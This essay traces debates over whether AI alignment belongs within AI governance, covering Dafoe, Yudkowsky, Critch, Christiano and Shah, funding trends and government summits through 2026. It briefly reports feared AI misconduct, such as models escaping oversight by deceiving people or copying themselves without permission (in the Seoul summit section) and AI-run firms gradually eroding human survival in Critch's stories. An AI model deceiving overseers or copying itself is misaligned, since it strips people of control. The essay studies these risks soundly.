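Shared expertise matters more on Dafoe's view of research. He guessed that about 80 percent of the value of governance research comes from things other than its answers, such as training people, earning them credibility and connecting them with decision-makers. For AI safety, he thought the answers mattered more but still accounted for less than half of the value. If he is roughly right, a researcher who studied the wrong question may still be useful when a different one turns out to matter, provided the skills carry over. These are one person's estimates, made while he was building a research field.

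A broad view also helps people notice work that falls between fields. 80,000 Hours suggests that academia is especially likely to neglect new fields and subjects at the intersection of two disciplines. For example, designing a test that would let inspectors verify an alignment technique without learning a company's secrets requires both engineers and people who understand treaties. A funder with separate budgets for alignment and governance could easily reject such a project under both. But a neglected area is not always an opportunity, because researchers may have left it after finding that nothing there works. Neglect is a good sign only when it has a bad reason, such as people not caring about those the work would help.

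The other reason to think broadly is uncertainty about which danger is real. If nobody knows whether misalignment, war or dictatorship is the greatest threat, exploring a neglected one is more valuable, because people can learn from the first few projects whether more would be worthwhile. Dafoe wanted a broad portfolio for this reason, but he also saw that it makes choosing harder, since anyone who gives every area some weight can no longer ignore most of them.

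A portfolio makes more sense for a large community than for a single donor. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues found that spreading money over all the layers of defence tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large. A donation of $1,000 hardly changes how much good the next dollar does in any field, so the donor can give it all to whichever field looks best at the time. People choosing a career usually have to pick one or two areas, and personal fit can matter more than the differences between fields. 80,000 Hours gives up to four points for fit, and four points is also the gap it needs to rank one problem above another with reasonable confidence. A gifted engineer who would make a mediocre diplomat may therefore do more good in alignment, even if governance is the better field for most people.

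## Why some alignment researchers rejected the framing

Dafoe's 2018 agenda made governance responsible for seeing that somebody solves alignment and that developers use the solution. For anyone who thinks a solution is a long way off, this puts things in the wrong order, because governments can't require a technique and companies can't adopt it until somebody has invented it.

### A technique nobody has yet

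Yudkowsky gave a very bleak account of how far off the technique was in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He thought human science and engineering could overcome every difficulty he named if given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that people were "not on course to solve" them in time and on the first try that mattered.

Yudkowsky thought that alignment might have simple, robust solutions, but that the first builders of AGI would have to work without them. His example came from the history of neural networks. Each artificial neuron applies a simple function to its input, and for decades most networks used sigmoids, S-shaped curves that squeeze any number into a fixed range. The standard sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter. Training multiplies the correction signal by this slope at every layer, so ten layers can shrink the signal by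 a factor of about a million. A simpler function, the ReLU, largely avoids this problem by turning negative numbers into zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. It can be written in one line, but researchers took decades to find, test and popularise it.

The passage is about engineering, but it also implies a limit on what institutions can do. Suppose dangerous systems are ten years away and the technique will take twenty-five years to develop. At that pace, research would finish fifteen years too late. An agreement that delayed the systems by fifteen years would close the gap, and so would research that went two and a half times as fast. But without any research, the agreement would only postpone the problem.

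Yudkowsky said that time and retries were missing, and governments can supply time more easily. They could make developers practise on weaker systems first, but that helps only if the lessons carry over to stronger ones.

Whether anyone can win fifteen years is a political question, and MIRI seems to have been pessimistic about that too. A reader called Raemon offered some rough guesses about MIRI's outlook in a comment on *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), a post by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Raemon guessed that MIRI expected whoever built AGI first to gain an overwhelming advantage, and that it thought dealing with most existing institutions was close to a waste of time because they were stuck in bad equilibria. If these guesses are right, the objection rests partly on a fact that Dafoe never disputed,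 that nobody had the technique, and partly on a forecast that institutions won't make time to find one. MIRI later changed its strategy.

Some oversight doesn't need the technique. Koen Holtman, another commenter on Critch's post, had worked for a medical equipment company. Such companies have to document every step of development and quality assurance. Regulators audit the documents and can keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough. Holtman thought governments could apply the same measures to companies developing powerful AI, without technical innovation. This is a good reply to the concern about delay. But an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedure without being able to tell whether the procedure produces a safe superhuman system, because nobody knows which steps would be enough.

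Critch himself held a milder version of the objection. Lawmakers usually demand only what looks achievable, so researchers need to make some progress on a technique before requiring it becomes politically possible. If the technique is ten years away instead of one, a large company can more easily call the demand unreasonable.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that good institutions would be enough to secure the benefits of advanced AI, but not the claim that alignment is part of governance. Similarly, brakes are part of road safety even though somebody had to invent them before a road authority could require them.

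### When "alignment" means everything

Part of the disagreement with Yudkowsky is over the word "alignment". *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an entry for the reference site Arbital, describes it as the subject of how to develop advanced machine intelligence so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world.

By Yudkowsky's definition, a system that writes ransomware for a criminal is misaligned because running it does harm, and so is one that faithfully serves a dictator. Christiano would call the first system aligned with the criminal. A developer who wants good outcomes has to ask who will use the system, when to launch it and how rivals will respond, so Yudkowsky's definition makes deployment part of alignment. Arbital's *AI alignment* lists topics that include arms races between AI developers and what safe development would look like if developers had nothing else to worry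 about. It treats giving a machine the right preferences as only the primary subproblem.

On this reading, governance is part of alignment, not the reverse. Like Dafoe's definition of governance, Yudkowsky's definition of alignment combines a broad aim with narrower means, in his case the design of the machine. Each aim is broad enough to include the other field, but the means are not. Pongo's complaint that Dafoe's definition seemed to cover the whole problem applies equally to Arbital's definition.

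Critch doubted that this wide use of "alignment" would last outside "a relatively cloistered community". AI researchers already used the word for getting a system to do what a person or institution wants. He thought that AI governance, at least in democracies, was basically already about the broader problem, which he suggested calling "humanitarian AI governance". This was much the same task that Yudkowsky called "alignment", but Critch treated alignment as a part of governance, while Yudkowsky treated governance as a part of alignment.

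MIRI didn't always use the wide sense either. In a talk at Google that the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the problem as aligning smarter-than-human AI with its operators' goals, which is close to the narrow sense. But in February 2025 the wide definition still opened Yudkowsky's *AI alignment* page on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place.

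Suppose everyone agrees to call the whole task "making AI go well", as Christiano did. "Alignment" then means building systems that try to do what their operators want, and "governance" means the institutions. Yudkowsky and Dafoe can agree that the task includes both and that races between developers make it harder. They no longer need to settle which field contains the other, but they can still disagree about how hard alignment is and how much time institutions could secure for work on alignment.

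Yudkowsky's other substantive claim also still applies under the new terminology. He wrote that building an advanced AI and getting it to produce good outcomes are not separate problems. He pointed out that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that don't fall down, and he thought alignment should likewise be an ordinary part of building an advanced agent.

If he is right, governance becomes harder. A regulator can order carmakers to fit better brakes to an existing model, but engineers have to make a bridge stable when they design it. Rules for AI would also have to apply from the start of the design, and a developer who began work on alignment shortly before launch would be too late.

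Experience with language models is some evidence against Yudkowsky's claim. OpenAI trained GPT-3 first, then turned it into InstructGPT in a separate stage that used far less compute. But nobody could check whether that stage gave the model the right aims, and Yudkowsky's claim is about far more capable systems.

### Many people and many systems

Critch agreed with the governance researchers that intent alignment was not the main danger, but disagreed with anyone who concluded that the rest of the problem was non-technical.

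Critch and Krueger (2020), in *ARCHES* (short for "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety"), asked how technical researchers could pay more attention to humanity's survival. They discussed 29 research directions and focused on "prepotent" AI. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* defines a system as prepotent if its development would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people couldn't stop it. Such a system needn't outperform people at everything. For example, software that ran most of the world's factories might qualify even if it was bad at philosophy.

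In Critch's terms, intent alignment is usually a "single/single" problem, with one person and one AI system, whereas humanity's survival depends on "multi/multi" problems, with many of both. It isn't clear that "alignment" has a meaning in the multi/multi case, since humanity may not have one set of wishes for a system to follow.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch discussed which of these problems industry would solve unaided. He expected companies to work hard on single/single alignment because they want products that work as intended. Harm that arises from many small contributions is different, because preventing it is nobody's job. Shah, summarising the interview, gave the example of a patient who gets a huge medical bill because nobody filled in an authorisation form. The patient could have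 checked, and the doctor's office could have sent the form, so each can blame the other and the problem persists.

### Ten research areas, ranked

Later in 2020, Critch scored ten existing areas of research by how much he thought new contributions would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how much a researcher who is worried about extinction would learn from each area, and how neglected it was. He called the scores, all out of ten, entirely subjective.

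| Area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Reliability in conditions unlike those of training | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Preference learning | Working out what people want | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training systems that interact | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 8 |
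| Side-effect minimisation | Doing a task without unwanted effects | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Fairness | Constraining systems to make fair decisions | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | Holding systems and their makers to account | 8 | 3 | 7 |

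Preference learning, which ties for last place in helpfulness, included some of the best-known alignment research of the time. Critch thought preference learning and alignment work in general were unhelpful because progress would let companies release powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about them. He posted this on an alignment forum and apologised to anyone who might take offence.

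The areas near the bottom of the table score well because they help with what Critch called "governance demands", social and political pressures for AI to have or avoid certain effects, such as the demand that AI be fair. A computer scientist who anticipates a demand can start to publish methods for meeting it, which makes the demand harder to dismiss as impossible and eventually helps companies comply. Critch considered this the most important thing a computer scientist could do for humanity's survival, so in his view some of the most valuable technical work serves governance directly.

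Christiano questioned the claim that better alignment mostly leads developers to launch products sooner. Suppose a developer launches a product once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 100, and expects to launch with 60 for reliability and 40 for speed. If research raises reliability to 70, the developer can launch when speed is only 30. The launch comes sooner, but the product is also more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much more than other factors in such decisions that one can treat it as the only one. On his view, the developer waits until reliability reaches 60, so research just makes the launch come sooner.

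The Uber crash fits Christiano's account better, because Uber's engineers gave up a safety device to make the car look better against competitors. Critch may still be right about products whose failures cost the company a lot. If he is right only some of the time, 1 out of 10 is too low a score for alignment.

Shah's reply was more damaging because it used Critch's own standard. In a comment on the post, he pointed out that most governance demands will be for properties described loosely in ordinary language, such as that AI systems should almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. Developers have to turn such a demand into a training signal, which is very close to preference learning. They also have to make sure the system still complies in unfamiliar situations, which is the aim of robustness research. Meeting the demands Critch cared about would therefore depend heavily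 on these two research areas, which had the lowest scores for helpfulness.

Another commenter, Daniel Filan, objected that Critch seemed too trusting of governance demands, because established companies can influence their regulator until the rules are lenient for them and strict for newcomers. Filan thought researchers should help only with legitimate demands. Critch agreed with this conclusion, but he still welcomed the European Union's data protection law because it started governments on deciding what companies' systems may do with information about people.

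### After an "alignment revolution"

Critch's case for computational social choice assumes that single/single alignment succeeds. He expected companies to sell the resulting systems widely, in what he called an "alignment revolution". Society would then become much more complicated, and events would move too fast for people to follow. Only algorithms could monitor other algorithms, and they would need agreed principles for combining many people's wishes. He thought it would be a terrible idea to leave those principles for future AI systems to work out, because people who hadn't studied the question couldn't tell whether the answer was reasonable.

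He calculated how safe AI systems would need to be at this scale. If people hand a task to an AI system a million times, and any one of these could end in catastrophe, each has to be about 99.99994 percent safe for a 55 percent chance that none of them does. This assumes the cases are independent, so the overall chance is 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 0.55. A technique that looks excellent in a thousand trials could still fall far short of that level of safety.

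Christiano thought that existing institutions could handle more of the change. Firms and governments could use aligned systems as individuals do, and systems that represent individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He agreed that a lot of important work would remain, and he considered improving institutions in anticipation of AI one of the most important things anyone could do for the world. But he didn't think this work would look much like AI research, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. He and Critch therefore disagreed more about who should do the work than about how much governance mattered.

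### Extinction by competition

Critch (2021) wrote the stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* because he hadn't yet described how multiple AI systems together might cause extinction. He imagines tech companies selling software that can do a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The automated firms trade mostly with one another, stop needing people, and produce so many cheap goods that nobody can show in court that they do harm. By the time people agree that the firms are working against human survival, everyone depends on them. The firms eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

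In a second version, companies automate engineers before managers. In a third, the banks automate too, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose influence. Every version ends the same way, because competitive pressure drives the process whoever takes each step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which other writers compared to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one person away.

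Critch drew two remedies from the stories: make sure that every system strongly prefers not to push people aside, and reduce the pressure to compete and design ways for companies to deal with one another more cooperatively. He considered both valuable and arguably necessary. He credited Zwetsloot and Dafoe with a similar outlook, but regretted that social scientists were doing most of the work on these processes, while technical researchers who were worried about extinction mostly ignored them.

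Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, and Christiano both thought the machines in these stories were misaligned in the ordinary way. Christiano asked why an aligned program running a company wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. Critch answered that the board would already have told it to check in less often, because the meetings slowed the company down. The program might warn that it would then follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board would tell it to go ahead. Each board would want the others to stop, but none could safely stop alone.

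Some of this disagreement is about whether alignment is all-or-nothing. Critch treats it as a matter of degree, so competition can reduce it gradually, with each owner's consent. In that case, misalignment and competition both contribute to the disaster, and preventing either one might prevent the disaster.

Christiano also doubted that caring about people would put a company at much of a disadvantage. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99 percent of income and a humane owner reinvests 95 percent, spending the rest on people. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, then by the time the whole economy has grown 10,000-fold, the humane owner still has about 69 percent of their original share of wealth. (Christiano's rough estimate was half.) The slower company in the earlier example of value erosion declined much more sharply because its handicap was larger.

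Critch accepted that supporting people would be only a small handicap in the long run, but he expected it to be larger early on, when ruthless companies could quickly overtake the rest. Neither he nor Christiano had measurements of the handicap. Critch's stories show that extinction with no single culprit is conceivable, but as Christiano's questions made clear, they don't explain how well-aligned machines would come to let their owners starve.

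In reply to the 2021 post, Kosoy also suggested that if each system is aligned with its owner, the owners could ask their systems to design successors that cooperate. Alignment would then solve much of the multi-agent problem too. She had earlier commented on the 2020 post that capable systems might turn out to cooperate well automatically, but that nothing guaranteed it. She thought priorities should depend on how hard each problem is, how fast each would progress anyway, and how much progress on one requires progress on the other.

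Critch wrote in his replies that he would change his mind and recommend that more researchers work on alignment if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want. But MIRI thought companies would fail even if they tried, and a company can try very hard with inadequate methods.

### Whether existing institutions will cope

Shah answered Dafoe's 2020 essay and Critch's interview together in his newsletter and found their arguments reasonably compelling. He had estimated a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from a failure of intent alignment if people concerned with the long-term future did no extra work on it. He was inclined to give structural and multi-agent risks a similar probability, though he found them harder to estimate. He had heard figures for misalignment ranging from below 1 percent to 80 percent, but most of those were not based on any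 assumption about extra work.

Critch thought extinction was far more likely to come from interactions between many people and systems than from a single misaligned system. Shah gave those interactions less weight because he expected governments, regulators and national security agencies to deal with many of them, especially any that could plausibly cause extinction. He pointed out that American institutions provide roads, water and electricity, teach children to read and have avoided nuclear war, but conceded that climate change counted against his view.

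Krueger, Critch's co-author, was more pessimistic than either Critch or Shah. He didn't expect commercial incentives to solve even single/single alignment well enough or soon enough, and he thought institutions might already be failing to keep up with technology. He offered a thought experiment in which everyone wakes up tomorrow a million times smarter. Shah roughly agreed with Krueger's prediction about that world but didn't find it persuasive, because basically all of his reasons for optimism depend on there being no such jump.

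Shah's expectation is reasonable if AI develops gradually and much weaker if it doesn't, so this assumption matters more than the list of things institutions do well. Roads and schools are evidence that institutions can manage problems over decades, with room to correct mistakes. They are little evidence of how institutions would handle a technology that changes greatly between one session of parliament and the next. The avoidance of nuclear war is better evidence, since the danger arrived quickly and one failure could have done enormous damage, but it is a single case and luck may have helped.

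Shah also compared how much good an extra hour of work would do in each field. He thought that people in the effective altruism community were putting perhaps ten to a hundred times as much effort into intent alignment as into governance and multi-agent problems. If the risks are equally large, alignment must be ten to a hundred times as tractable for another researcher to do as much good there, according to the 80,000 Hours formula. Shah thought alignment was more tractable because it is a single technical problem with less uncertainty, whereas the problems Dafoe raised require expertise in many subjects. He also doubted that technical research would help much with multi-agent problems, since people had mostly handled these through regulation.

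He didn't say how much more tractable alignment was, and he ended up unsure which field to recommend to someone with technical skills. For generalists he leaned towards governance, provided it suited them, and Critch agreed.

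## What the framing changed in research and funding, 2018–2022

In 2020 Shah thought the effective altruism community was putting perhaps ten to a hundred times as much effort into intent alignment as into governance and multi-agent problems. If the governance view had persuaded many people to change their research or funding, that gap should have narrowed by 2022. Governance research grew, but so did alignment research, and other events could explain much of the growth in both.

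### What Dafoe asked people to do

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe offered some tests for choosing a research question, but he didn't rank the work or ask anyone to leave alignment for governance. A question is more likely to be important if the answer would directly inform an urgent policy decision. It is more likely to be tractable if the researcher can describe a promising, well-defined way to study it, and more likely to be neglected if the answer wouldn't simply add to a company's or government's profit or power. He then suggested a simpler rule of beginning with the questions "that most grab you."

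In his 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe advised people choosing a career not to hunt for the most neglected problem. He suggested they get a feel for the research, then ask what they were good at, what interested them, and which scholars or policymakers they would be most comfortable among. A machine learning engineer who followed this advice would usually have stayed in technical work, so even complete agreement with Dafoe would have moved fewer people out of alignment than his claims about governance might suggest.

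In his 2020 essay, Dafoe asked for a "broad and diverse portfolio" of research, policy influence and field-building. He wanted the community to be like a metropolis, densely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking, not like an isolated island. But he didn't say how much should go to each part, so it is hard to tell whether anyone followed his advice. A community that spent 90 percent of its money on alignment and one that spent half could both claim to have done so.

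### Research as preparation for a decision

The essay also describes Dafoe's two-stage model of how research does good. Research first produces assets, such as technical solutions, a shared understanding of the risks, and advisers whom decision-makers trust. Those assets later help someone, perhaps a chief executive, a general or a head of state, make an important decision well.

Dafoe contrasted this with the "product model", in which research is valuable mainly because it answers a particular question. Vaccine research fits the product model well, since nearly all of its value comes from a vaccine that works. He thought the model underrated research in both fields, especially governance. He estimated that about 80 percent of the value of governance research, and more than half of the value of safety research, lay outside the answers. In his broader "field building model", most of the value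 comes from the people, skills and connections that research adds to the field.

These estimates affect how a funder should compare projects. Suppose a governance project's answers are worth 10 units and a safety project's are worth 20. If answers make up 20 percent of the value of governance research, the governance project is worth 50 units in total. If they make up 20 to 50 percent of the value of safety research, the safety project is worth 40 to 100. The governance project could therefore be slightly better than the safety project or only half as good, but a funder who compared only their answers would think the safety project was twice as good.

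Open Philanthropy, which made grants in both fields, gave a historical example that fits the two-stage model in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, two foundations funded a task force on Soviet nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and his co-authors wrote a report, and the president of one foundation arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then stayed behind to help draft the law that became the Nunn-Lugar Act. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads.

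Carter's report was a product, but his expertise and access to the senators were also assets. It is less clear how much difference any of this made, because the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, though Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect" on him and his colleagues. Credit is hard to assign here even though the people involved have described what happened, and it will be harder still in AI governance, where most of the big decisions lay ahead.

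Dafoe thought most people should still try to produce good research products. He pointed out that governments award science grants mainly on the merits of the research, even though they justify the spending by the expertise and new businesses it creates. He also expected the product model to fit better as problems became more urgent and specific, such as when someone must draft the constitution of an important new institution.

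The 80 percent figure is a guess by the head of a research centre that trained governance researchers, so he had relevant experience but also an interest in the conclusion. The model also makes progress hard to judge, because before the decisions arrive an observer can count only people, papers and connections. Those counts would be the same whether the advisers being trained had good ideas or bad ones. GovAI's director later described 2023 as a moment the centre had spent years preparing for, which is how the model is meant to work.

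### The growth of GovAI

Dafoe's centre, GovAI, grew but remained small. By 2020 it reported 21 affiliates and collaborators and a core team of nine researchers, up from five in 2018. It counted two major reports and 15 academic publications that year, compared with "over 10" outputs of all kinds in 2018. The 2020 count is generous because it includes forthcoming papers and work that other organisations led. One of the two reports had 59 authors, including three GovAI researchers and six affiliates.

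In 2021 GovAI left Oxford, became a nonprofit and raised $3.8 million for the coming years. The EA Forum entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* puts Open Philanthropy's contribution up to July 2022 at nearly $3 million. By then the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. These figures may understate the support GovAI received, because it spent its first years inside the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy awarded the institute £13.3 million in 2018, but that award covered much more than governance.

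GovAI also reported that the Windfall Clause had inspired the Partnership on AI, an industry and nonprofit body, to launch an initiative on shared prosperity. A 2020 paper on cooperative AI, which Dafoe wrote with several DeepMind researchers, led to a $15 million foundation for research on cooperation, about four times what GovAI raised for itself in 2021. The paper urged AI researchers to build systems that can cooperate and help people cooperate. One of the largest financial results of a governance centre's work was therefore more money for technical research, which is hard to describe as a shift from one field to the other.

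### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants that it had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. It also guessed how much of each grant supported governance rather than other work, such as the grantee's alignment work.

| Year | Grants on the list | Grants more than 90% for governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
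| 2019 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 |

The list gives no sums, so the jump in the number of grants in 2020 doesn't show how much spending changed. The only governance grant of 2019 went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a whole research centre at Georgetown University, but it counts the same as a grant for one researcher's project. Open Philanthropy also warned that its spending on governance varied greatly from year to year, depending on staff time and on which opportunities it found.

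Open Philanthropy said it was cautious about governance partly because it often couldn't tell whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. This concern was separate from how important the field is. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy had encountered this "sign uncertainty" more often in governance than in its grants for technical alignment research.

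A calculation in the same post illustrates how a risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If a second $1 million grant has the same chance of success but also a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value is 20 units, or one for every $50,000. A funder could therefore agree with Dafoe about the breadth of the problem and still find more good alignment projects to fund.

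The records of technical grants don't allow a clean comparison. In April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $14.5 million for alignment projects on deep learning, according to its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. In November it recommended another $5.2 million for the Center for AI Safety, which does technical research and field-building, according to *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. On the governance side, Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records a July 2022 award of $5.1 million over three years. These are individual awards, not yearly totals, but the April award alone was almost four times GovAI's listed funding up to that July.

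The total for both fields was rising. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fits a straight line to the yearly amounts from 2015 to 2021 and finds an increase of about $9.3 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The line accounts for only 42 percent of the variation between years, so the growth was very uneven.

*A genealogy of AI safety* reports a much larger increase in governance funding, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and links it to ChatGPT. The 2018 figure seems too low, because Dafoe's annual report for that year mentions a $276,000 grant to GovAI and a $250,000 grant for a joint project, which total $526,000. The real increase was probably large but well short of 46-fold.

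### Counting people

Staff numbers at individual organisations also grew, but adding them up requires deciding what counts as governance. AI Impacts, which studies the likely course and consequences of AI, went from two to seven full-time staff in 2022, according to Stewart and Grace (2022). Epoch AI, founded that April to forecast the development of AI, had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time, according to its *2022 impact report*. Epoch says it wants to enable better governance, but its daily work is measuring trends in machine learning. Counting both groups as governance would make the field look far bigger relative to GovAI's nine researchers in 2020, while counting them as technical would hide work that Dafoe had included in his agenda.

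80,000 Hours, which gave Dafoe an early platform, also received grants from Open Philanthropy in 2018, 2019 and 2020 that appear on the governance list. Open Philanthropy intended the grants partly to support advice on AI policy careers, but guessed that less than 35 percent of each grant served governance. The grants don't show how many people changed careers because of that advice.

### Would governance have grown anyway?

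Some funders were already worried that governance work was lagging before Dafoe published anything. Early in 2017, Sebastian Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism reported in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* that AI safety spending had roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015, and that budgets for AI strategy, as people then called governance, grew by only about 20 percent in 2016. Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* repeated his conclusion that strategy, outreach and policy work had not kept up. Dewey (2017), who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, was already separating "strategic risks", which depend on how powerful actors respond to AI, from misalignment risks.

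Open Philanthropy also funded Dafoe's work at Yale in 2017, the year he finished the first draft of the agenda. The funder's interest may therefore have helped produce the argument that later justified more funding. Dafoe wrote the 2020 essay while at the Future of Humanity Institute. In a comment on it, a researcher at Cambridge said that colleagues at two centres there would agree with a lot of it. The comment is evidence that the view was popular, but people who already held it didn't need the essay to persuade them.

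Governments were publishing national AI strategies and rivalry between the United States and China was growing, which gave funders another reason to pay for governance work. Jeffrey Ding's 2018 study of China's AI strategy, cited by dozens of news outlets, was one of GovAI's most widely reported early publications. At least half of the 14 governance grants of 2020 went to security and foreign-policy organisations, including the Wilson Center and the Center for a New American Security. The rivalry could explain this pattern, but so could Dafoe's argument, because he wanted experts on great-power politics to work on AI.

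GPT-3 makes the timing even harder to interpret. OpenAI introduced it in mid-2020, a few months before Dafoe's essay, and it gave people a new reason to take every kind of AI risk seriously. Any comparison of funding before and after the essay would therefore include GPT-3's effects as well as the essay's.

Governance's share of the money would be more informative than the total. If Dafoe persuaded funders that governance had been undervalued, its share should have risen. If GPT-3 made all AI risks seem closer, spending on alignment and governance should have risen together. Open Philanthropy's list can't show which happened, because it has no sums and leaves out purely technical grants.

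Even a rising share could be due to the rivalry with China, so it also matters which topics grew. Geopolitics gives funders little reason to pay for work on who should control a superintelligence or how to share a windfall, so growth in that work would suggest that Dafoe and his colleagues had an influence. GovAI produced the Windfall Clause, but in that case the group was studying its own proposal. Better evidence would be outside institutions taking up these questions, or funders citing the agenda when they explained a grant. Open Philanthropy wrote only that its priorities "overlap with" those in the 2020 essay and aren't identical to them, which shows agreement but not influence.

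A comparison with funders who had no ties to effective altruism would also help. If their spending on AI policy grew just as fast, Dafoe's argument probably added little to the total. Researchers who entered the field could say what drew them in, although people often misremember why they changed careers.

On the available evidence, the framing seems to have done more to organise a small group of sympathetic researchers than to redirect large sums of money. The agenda listed questions for newcomers to work on, and GovAI hired some of those newcomers. Open Philanthropy already wanted this work done, and governments were creating demand for people who could do it.

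### Alignment research over the same years

Alignment research didn't shrink as governance work grew. *Timeline of AI safety* records that the Alignment Forum, Shah's newsletter, an Open Philanthropy fellowship programme and several new research groups all began in 2018, the year of Dafoe's agenda. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* quotes estimates of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017 and about $40 million for spending by effective altruists alone in 2019. The estimates cover different donors, so they don't give an exact growth rate, but the increase is too large for that difference alone to explain.

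The main funder also did not reorganise its work to make alignment a part of governance. In 2022 its awards to the Center for AI Safety and the Center for a New American Security both came under one programme, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Dewey was already running a programme on those risks in 2017, before the agenda appeared. This arrangement is closer to Christiano's tree, in which alignment and governance are separate branches of a larger problem with a neutral name.

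## Where governments have placed alignment since 2023

Open Philanthropy had grouped alignment and governance together under risks from advanced AI. Governments did something similar in November 2023, at a summit the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, warned that the most capable general-purpose models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. They said that people might deliberately misuse the models, or might unintentionally fail to control them, a problem they connected with "alignment with human intent".

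These are roughly the misuse and accident categories that most analysts used before Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about structural risk. The declaration has no structural category. The signatories mentioned accelerating investment as a reason to act quickly, but not the possibility that competition between developers, or between the signatories themselves, might itself make AI more dangerous.

The governments said the risks arose partly because people don't fully understand, and so can't easily predict, what these models can do. They said companies that build unusually powerful models therefore had "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing and other measures. The governments themselves agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write policies suited to those risks, which could differ by country. Nobody promised to solve alignment or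 to make developers use a solution, so the commitments fell short of what Dafoe's 2018 agenda had asked of governance.

How much attention later summits gave alignment depended on the host. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers named severe risks that included a model's ability or tendency to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Sixteen companies promised there to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, which they would choose themselves, and to hold back any model they couldn't keep below those levels. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 was mostly about access, sustainability and work, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. A year later, at the summit in New Delhi, the British government announced new money for alignment research.

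### Two institutes with new names

The United Kingdom launched an AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, and the United States announced its own the same week. Both were meant to test models and advance the science of testing, but neither could stop a company from releasing a model.

In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Both lists are mostly about misuse. The new names alone would suggest that both governments had dropped alignment.

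In July 2025 the White House published an AI action plan that called for research on interpretability, control and robustness. A week later the British government announced a £15 million fund, the Alignment Project, and called alignment one of the most urgent technical challenges of the time, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK AI Security Institute, recently renamed from the AI Safety Institute, was to run the fund.

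On its website, the AI Security Institute describes its work as research "to enable advanced AI governance". This description supports the claim that governance depends on technical research better than the claim that governance includes it.

### What the British money pays for

Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that, at the launch, researchers could apply for up to £1 million per project, Amazon Web Services provided £5 million of cloud computing credits, and venture funding was planned for companies working on alignment. Grants typically start at £50,000, according to the UK government's notice for applicants, *The Alignment Project*.

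The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in thirteen, and announced the results in February 2026 in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then, new partners had raised the total to £27 million. That would average £450,000 per project if all of it went to those 60, but it isn't clear that it did. The institute called the £27 million the total available and was planning a second round that summer, while according to The Alignment Project's own page, more than £27 million was awarded in the first round.

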